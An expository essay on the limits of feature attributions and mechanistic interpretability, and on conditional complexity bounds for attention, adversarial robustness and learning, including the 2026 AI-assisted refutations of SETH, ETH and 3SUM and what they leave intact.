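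Some proposals use Shapley values to choose which reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares the applicant with people who passed. It sorts the features into six groups and runs the model on all 64 combinations of the applicant's groups and the other person's, so the Shapley values are exact and add up to the whole difference between the two scores. The paper acknowledges that this does not show that the lender chose an appropriate person for the comparison. The procedure also does not identify which feature in a group to name, so an applicant might not learn whether the problem was a high balance or a low credit limit.

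Lenders also have to decide how to check that a reason is faithful to the model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three published measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, tests whether the stated reasons would produce the decision without the other features. Another, comprehensiveness, tests whether the decision changes when the stated reasons are removed. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a recent default or a very low income, and an applicant has both. Giving the default as the only reason does well on sufficiency, because a default is enough for rejection, but fails on comprehensiveness, because the model would still reject the applicant for low income. Shanklin and colleagues argue that lenders have to choose the test according to the purpose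 of the notice.

Shapley values can be used to explain in a credit notice why an applicant scored lower than someone who passed. They answer a version of that question by construction, so the theorem is not an objection to this use. But the notices are also meant to help people improve their credit, and the theorem matters for that purpose. Under model B, a comparison with someone who has no accounts would count the applicant's four accounts as 40 points in their favour, even though closing one would raise the score by 10.

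The European Union's AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk, but Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that the rules for such systems will not apply until December 2027. Caraker and colleagues argue that developers will then have to disclose unstable attributions as a foreseeable source of risk.

### Where attributions can still help

The theorem is a worst-case result about a rich class of models, and a developer may know that a particular model is simpler. If the model is linear, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient all recover its behaviour exactly. Restrictions on the model's shape can also help. Suppose a lender adds up separate points for each feature, and the points for accounts can only rise or only fall as the number of accounts grows. This rules out Model B, and an attribution of 40 relative to someone with no accounts then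 means that the points rise.

A model's simplicity does not by itself make its feature attributions reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues studied one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction for between 25% and 50% of these models. This result is an average rather than a worst case, although the researchers chose the family of models and the baseline.

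Attributions can also suggest what to test. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats them as one signal alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. If a saliency map highlights a hospital's watermark, for example, a developer can remove the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the map is misleading, the developer loses some time but doesn't base a conclusion on the map alone. The risk is that the map misses a watermark the model does use, and nobody thinks to check.

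Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. But they also describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar claim. Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". All three papers overstate the theorem, which limits how much anyone can infer from an attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, for example, satisfy both completeness and linearity.

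### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a network to work out which algorithm it carries out and which of its parts carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function that a simple perceptron can't compute. The researchers found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the unit's activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

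They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each candidate by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These interventions are a much stricter test than comparing inputs and outputs, but they still did not single out one explanation.

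The counts somewhat exaggerate the variety, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different explanations. But some of the explanations involve different algorithms, and preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Researchers disagree about whether large language models have the same problem. In the small networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. But training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, up to about four gates. A large language model has far more units than these networks and also performs far more tasks, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

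Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which shows that the problem can arise with real data. The result is weaker evidence about large networks, because the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network. They accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

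*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a reason to expect the problem to persist in large networks, which often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. When researchers disable one pathway, others may compensate. The paper suggests more targeted interventions to tell the pathways apart. Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so the evidence for these models consists of individual cases.

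How much it matters that an explanation is unique depends on what the explanation is for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish an ambitious approach, which aims to understand completely how a model works, from a pragmatic one, which aims for useful results on specific safety tasks. Thousands of incompatible explanations are a direct problem for the ambitious approach, but the pragmatic approach can still work if they make the same predictions in the situations that matter.

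Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who take the pragmatic approach still need to establish when their results will carry over to new situations. For example, researchers might change one layer's activity and find that a language model starts refusing harmful requests. This would show that the layer affects refusals for the prompts they tried, but not that they have found the only mechanism behind refusals or that the same change will work against a new kind of attack.

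## Limits of information and limits of computation after October 2026

Feature attributions leave out facts about a model that no calculation can recover from the attributions alone. Other theorems concern answers that the available information determines but that may take far too long to compute. Many of these theorems assume unproved conjectures, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted several of the best-known conjectures. One of them had supported the claim that the time needed to compute exact attention, the step in which a language model compares every word with every other, must grow with nearly the square of the text's length.

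### Missing answers and slow answers

Suppose a thief knows only that the four digits of a bicycle lock's combination add up to 20. There are 633 such combinations, and no computer can work out the right one from the sum alone. This limit is information-theoretic, like the fairness identity, which holds even for a scorer who knows everyone's exact risk. A thief who also has the lock can try all 10,000 combinations. If the lock had 40 dials, trying every combination at a billion a second would take more than 10^23 years, even though the lock determines the answer.

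Limits on computation can disappear when somebody finds a better method. For example, a lock with 40 dials of ten digits each has 10^40 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 400 tries to open it.

Proving that no better method exists is extremely difficult. Theorists measure the work a problem requires partly by the size of the smallest circuit that solves it. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that nobody has proved that any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, needs circuits that grow faster than in proportion to the input. Theorists therefore usually prove something weaker, either that a restricted class of algorithms must be slow or that every algorithm must be slow if some conjecture is true.

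### A robust classifier that is hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, took the first approach. They list four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable to adversarial examples:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but the computation takes too long.
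4. Researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

The trade-off theorems mostly concern the first two. Bubeck and colleagues offer evidence that a shortage of data is not the obstacle. Suppose a developer knows that one of 2^1,000 candidate classifiers is robust. The number of examples needed to identify a good one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each doubling of the candidates adds a fixed number of examples. A few thousand times that fixed number would be plenty, but if the developer has to test the candidates one by one, the search will never finish.

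The result assumes that the set of possible data distributions is reasonably small, as it is when a neural network of moderate size could have generated the data. A "modest" number of examples here means one that grows as a fixed power of the number of dimensions, which could still be more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

Their main theorem shows that the third explanation is possible. They constructed a task with two classes of points in d dimensions. In most directions, the points of both classes follow the same bell curve. In a few hidden directions the classes are far apart, though each class still matches the bell curve in many statistics, such as average and variance. A robust classifier has to use the hidden directions, and an algorithm that examines other directions learns almost nothing about where the hidden ones are.

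The theorem covers statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data. Such an algorithm might ask what share of examples have a positive label and a first feature above 2, and it receives an answer with a small error. Bubeck and colleagues proved three things about their task:

- A simple linear classifier, which is quick to train, is accurate on unaltered examples.
- A moderate number of examples is enough to determine a classifier that resists even large changes.
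- A statistical-query algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d to find a classifier that resists even small changes. This is true even if the answers to its queries are extraordinarily precise.

The theorem does not depend on any conjecture, and it covers a broad class of algorithms, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. It does not cover methods such as nearest neighbour, which compares individual examples, though Bubeck and colleagues expect those to fail on this task too. They knew of only one group of problems that are this hard for statistical-query algorithms but still have fast algorithms, and those problems involve solving systems of linear equations in a finite number system.

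However, the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that the robust features in photographs are hidden in this way. Benchmark results at least partly support the fourth explanation, since better training raised the same network's robust accuracy on the same data.

Attackers have limited computing power too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task in which every input comes with a digital signature, a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce quickly. The classifier refuses to answer if the signature doesn't match the input. Adversarial examples still exist, but finding one means forging a signature, which would take far too long if standard cryptographic assumptions are true. The result is a proof of principle, since ordinary photographs don't come with signatures. It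 shows that proving adversarial examples exist isn't always enough to determine how safe a system is against real attackers.

### From satisfiability to attention

Theorists took the second approach with attention. For each word, a language model computes three lists of numbers, which researchers call a query, a key and a value. It scores every pair of words by multiplying one word's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. The output for word i is an average of the values, weighted by the exponentials of these scores:

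output i = Σ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ), where both sums run over every word j.

If there are only two words, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 88% and 12%. A text of 1,000 words requires a million scores, and a text of a million words requires a trillion. The input and output grow only in proportion to the length of the text, so a faster method might exist that never calculates all the scores.

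Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that no such method exists if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that a list of conditions holds. In k-SAT, each condition mentions at most k variables and is met if at least one of them has the required value. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. SETH was the conjecture that for every ε above zero, there is some k for which k-SAT takes about 2^((1−ε)n) steps or more, so the best possible exponent gets arbitrarily close to n as k grows.

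The first part of the proof converts satisfiability into the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of N vectors made of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same position. The conversion works as follows:

1. Split the variables into two halves. With 40 variables, each half has 2^20, or about a million, possible settings.
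2. Write a vector for each setting of each half, with one entry per condition. The entry is 0 if the setting meets the condition by itself and 1 if it doesn't.
3. A vector from the first half and a vector from the second are orthogonal exactly when the two settings together meet every condition.
4. Suppose an algorithm could find an orthogonal pair in about N^1.9 steps instead of N². Since N is 2^(n/2), it would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95n) steps, for every k. This would contradict SETH.

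Suppose that at least one of Ann and Bob must come to a party and at least one must stay away. "Ann comes" meets only the first condition, so its vector is (0, 1), where 0 marks a condition that is met. "Bob stays away" meets only the second, so its vector is (1, 0). These vectors are orthogonal, so the two choices together meet both conditions, and Ann can come without Bob.

The second part converts the orthogonal vectors problem into an attention computation. Duman Keles and colleagues recode the vectors so that an orthogonal pair has the largest possible product, t, while every other pair has at most t − 1. They use one list as queries and the other as keys, and multiply the keys by C = 2 ln N. In the simplest version of the proof, which leaves out the division in the formula above, each output is a sum of N exponentials. With N = 1,000, a product of t contributes a million times as much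 as a product of t − 1. A thousand non-orthogonal pairs therefore add up to at most a thousandth of one orthogonal pair, so checking each output shows whether an orthogonal pair exists. A fast algorithm for attention would therefore also solve orthogonal vectors quickly.

### The conditions on the attention bound

The proof by Duman Keles and colleagues needs vectors whose length d grows faster than log n, where n is now the number of words. Alman and Song, in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, reduced this to a multiple of log n, and their bound allows small errors in the output. They showed that, assuming SETH, attention takes nearly quadratic time when the vectors' entries can be as large as some multiple of √(log n). When the entries are much smaller than √(log n), their algorithm takes nearly linear time.

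The proofs work only if one match outweighs all the other words combined, so its score has to exceed the others by about ln n, where n is the number of words. Alman and Song divide each score by d, so entries of size B give scores of at most B², and B has to be around √(ln n). For a million words, √(ln n) is about 3.7, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

With smaller entries, a short polynomial can replace the exponential. If the scores are close to zero, for example, exp(s) is roughly 1 + s, and the top line of the attention formula becomes

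Σ (1 + qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ = Σ vⱼ + qᵢ·(Σ kⱼ vⱼ).

The sums on the right are the same for every query, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. Alman and Song use longer polynomials in much the same way. They suggest their result explains why engineers had found attention easier to speed up when the entries were small or needed only a few bits.

In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2025) extended the argument to models that replace attention with a faster mechanism. They represent each document by a vector of the keywords it contains. Two documents with no keywords in common have orthogonal vectors, so finding the least similar pair among n documents is at least as hard as the orthogonal vectors problem. A single unit of ordinary attention can decide whether a sufficiently dissimilar pair exists. If SETH is true, no model that runs in much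 less than quadratic time can decide this for every large collection, whatever its design.

Alman and Yu's theorem implies that a faster model must fail on some collections of documents, but these may be collections that nobody would assemble. The bound applies to total running time, so a model that does less computation per step could still do the task by taking more steps. Alman and Yu therefore go too far when they conclude that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable in any task that involves document similarity.

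### The refutations

The first conjectures were refuted at the start of October. According to the 3SUM conjecture, deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes roughly n² steps. Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, gave an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. They also refuted a similar conjecture about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, credit Anthropic with finding both algorithms. In November they added a simpler method for 3SUM and extended the refutation to sums of any larger odd number of terms.

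The exponent 1.9992 disproves the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed exponent below 2. Ignoring constants, the lower exponent saves less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers compared with an exponent of 2.

Later in the month, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms count the solutions of a k-SAT problem, for any fixed k, in

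2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps.

On hearing the news, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) gave the running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The same is true of k-SAT for every fixed k, so the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is also false.

The exponent shrinks very slowly relative to n. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the big-O constant, it is 97% of n for a million variables. It falls to 2% when n is 2^1,000,000, a number with about 300,000 decimal digits.

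Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with an example of three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, a program can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply the results.

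The method gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule with switch 3, using (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. At T = 0 this is the original problem. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits into two parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the total follows the line 5 − 2T. A program given the line's height and slope at T = 1 can therefore calculate the correct count, 5, at T = 0. Large problems produce more complicated curves, and most of the difficulty is in finding enough points where the problem nearly splits.

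No one will run these algorithms on a real problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem has to be before the proven running time beats the best older methods:

| | Size at which the new bound wins |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's algorithm, as many conditions as variables | about 2^33,858 conditions |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | about 2^420 conditions |
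| Anthropic's algorithm with improvements, any 3-SAT problem | about 2^8,600,000,000 variables |
| OpenAI's algorithm, as many conditions as variables | about 2^44,000,000,000 conditions |

Even the smallest of these numbers is about 10^126, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Dias and Lima reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's algorithm by tracing the constants through its proof.

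Further tuning is unlikely to help much. Each round of Anthropic's method squares the number of pieces it must handle but reduces the exponent by only a constant factor. Majdoddin estimates that no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan can outperform the alternatives on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. A usable algorithm would need a different idea, which someone may find.

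### What the old proofs still establish

The refutations did not expose errors in the proofs that relied on these conjectures. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes the chains of reductions as intact but without a valid source of hardness. Theorists can therefore look for another conjecture to start the chains.

Brunner and colleagues found one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Nine years before ETH, Stearns and Hunt proposed that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't reach this speed. For a million variables and ε = 0.01, the exponent would have to fall from a million to about 871,000, and for larger problems the required saving grows much faster than the saving the new algorithms provide.

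Many bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form under this older hypothesis. ETH implied that no algorithm could decide in 2^o(n) steps whether a network of n points can be coloured with three colours so that linked points have different colours. The older hypothesis rules out 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps instead. Brunner and colleagues list about 20 such replacements and contrast them with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". The new bounds can't distinguish exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor.

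The 1990 hypothesis does not support the quadratic bound on attention. An algorithm that found orthogonal vectors in N^1.9 steps would solve satisfiability in 2^(0.95n) steps, which would not contradict the hypothesis. That running time would have been sensational in September 2026, but the new algorithms are already faster for fixed k and large enough n.

The attention bound survives because its proof uses SETH only to derive the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which Huang and Chen (2026) assume directly in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*. The conjecture is that for every ε above zero there is some c for which no algorithm can find an orthogonal pair between two lists of n vectors of length c log n in n^(2−ε) steps. SETH implies this conjecture but does not follow from it, so refuting SETH leaves the conjecture open. Two arbitrary lists of vectors need not come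 from any k-SAT problem, and Chukhin notes that the new algorithms are not known to find orthogonal pairs any faster.

The evidence for the conjecture is now weaker, though. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another conjecture that had supported the hardness of orthogonal vectors when the vectors are moderately long. The proof came almost entirely from a long chat with one AI model and refinements by a second.

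Quadratic lower bounds still have some support, because the conversion from satisfiability works for conditions of any length, while the new algorithms are fast only when the length has a fixed limit. Brunner and colleagues note that the corresponding conjecture for conditions of unlimited length is still open. If it is true, no algorithm can solve the orthogonal vectors problem in n^(2−ε) steps for vectors of every length, even if the number of steps may also grow as a fixed power of the vectors' length. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) explores an intermediate conjecture, in which the length of the conditions grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, as a new basis for quadratic bounds.

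Chukhin also proved part of the orthogonal vectors conjecture outright, for circuits with a fixed number of layers. Such circuits need at least n^(2−ε) gates when the vectors' length is a suitable power of log n. These circuits therefore can't do much better than checking every pair, but circuits of unrestricted depth are far more powerful.

### Consequences for learning

Some theorems about learning also assumed ETH. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, 2025) studied whether a learner can save computing time by using more data. In their construction, every useful training example contains the same satisfiability problem and a position number, and the label is the digit at that position in an encoded solution.

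A learner with unlimited time needs only a few examples, because once it sees the problem, it can solve it and work out every other label. A learner with a number of examples proportional to n doesn't have to solve the problem, because the labels reveal most of the encoded solution. Between these extremes, the labels reveal too few digits of the solution for the learner to read it off, so the learner must compute it.

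Blanc and colleagues proved a sharp version of this trade-off under a form of ETH that covers randomized algorithms. Learning takes exponential time when the number of examples is below a certain fraction of n, but it is fast with a constant factor more data. The October algorithms removed the basis for this version. A weaker version assumes only that P ≠ NP, which remains open. It shows that a learner whose number of examples grows only like log n can't run in polynomial time.

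The proof also works from a weaker assumption about the difficulty of the underlying problem, but it then gives a weaker trade-off. A randomized version of the 1990 hypothesis should therefore restore most of the sharp result, with n^(1−ε) examples in place of a fixed fraction of n. Computing time and data would still be partly interchangeable, but the proof would locate the change less exactly.

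The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues still holds because it never depended on ETH. But it covers only statistical-query algorithms, and that restriction now looks more important. The known exceptions to such limits are algebraic methods for solving equations, and Fischer observes that algebraic algorithms also refuted the central conjectures of 2026. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the failure of one broad class of algorithms as evidence that every algorithm must fail, though it doesn't mean that an algebraic method will find robust classifiers.

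### What a conditional bound means for a builder

Engineers were avoiding quadratic attention well before the proofs. Alman and Yu describe methods such as Reformer and Performer, which approximate attention, and models such as Mamba, which replace it. These often run in close to linear time, but they can lose accuracy, and their advantages don't always hold for longer inputs. FlashAttention instead computes exact attention, but uses much less memory and runs faster in practice. It still compares every pair of words, so it doesn't contradict any quadratic bound.

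Faster algorithms with almost perfect accuracy also exist when the vectors are short. For vectors of length d, Huang and Chen's algorithm takes about n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)) steps, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. For a million words, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Length of the vectors | Exponent | Steps for a million words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 million |
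| 4 or 5 | 4/3 | 100 million |
| 6 or 7 | 3/2 | 1 billion |
| 8 or 9 | 8/5 | 4 billion |
| 128 | 1.97 | 650 billion |
| Direct method, any length | 2 | 1 trillion |

Language models commonly use vectors of length 128. At that length the algorithm saves little, even ignoring the constant factors, which grow with the length. It could help more if a model's vectors vary in only a few independent directions, because a program can then replace them with shorter ones. The table is also consistent with the quadratic bound, because the exponent is below 2 for any fixed length but approaches 2 as the vectors get longer. If the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, no single exponent below 2 works for every length.

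The attention bound therefore constrains developers only in a limited sense. They do accept quadratic computation or give up exactness, but they do so because nobody had a better algorithm, and they would have faced the same choice without the theorem. The theorem adds a reason not to expect a method that is fast and accurate on every input. A company that announced one would also be claiming to have solved a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades, and a customer should ask which inputs it tested.

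Fischer describes such conjectures as marking the frontier of what algorithms can do, not as dogmas. On this view, a builder can use a conditional bound to see where the difficulty lies. Alman and Song's conditions, for example, suggest keeping the entries small. Their bound does not give the running time for a particular text on a particular chip or show that ordinary documents resemble the hard cases.

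Refuting a conjecture can have just as little practical effect. Disproving the orthogonal vectors conjecture would not automatically make attention faster, because the proofs turn a fast attention algorithm into a fast one for orthogonal vectors, not the other way round. Even if a faster method for attention followed, an exponent like the one for 3SUM would save about 1% of the steps for a million words. A developer deciding whether to replace exact attention would learn more by testing it and the replacement on documents that customers submit.
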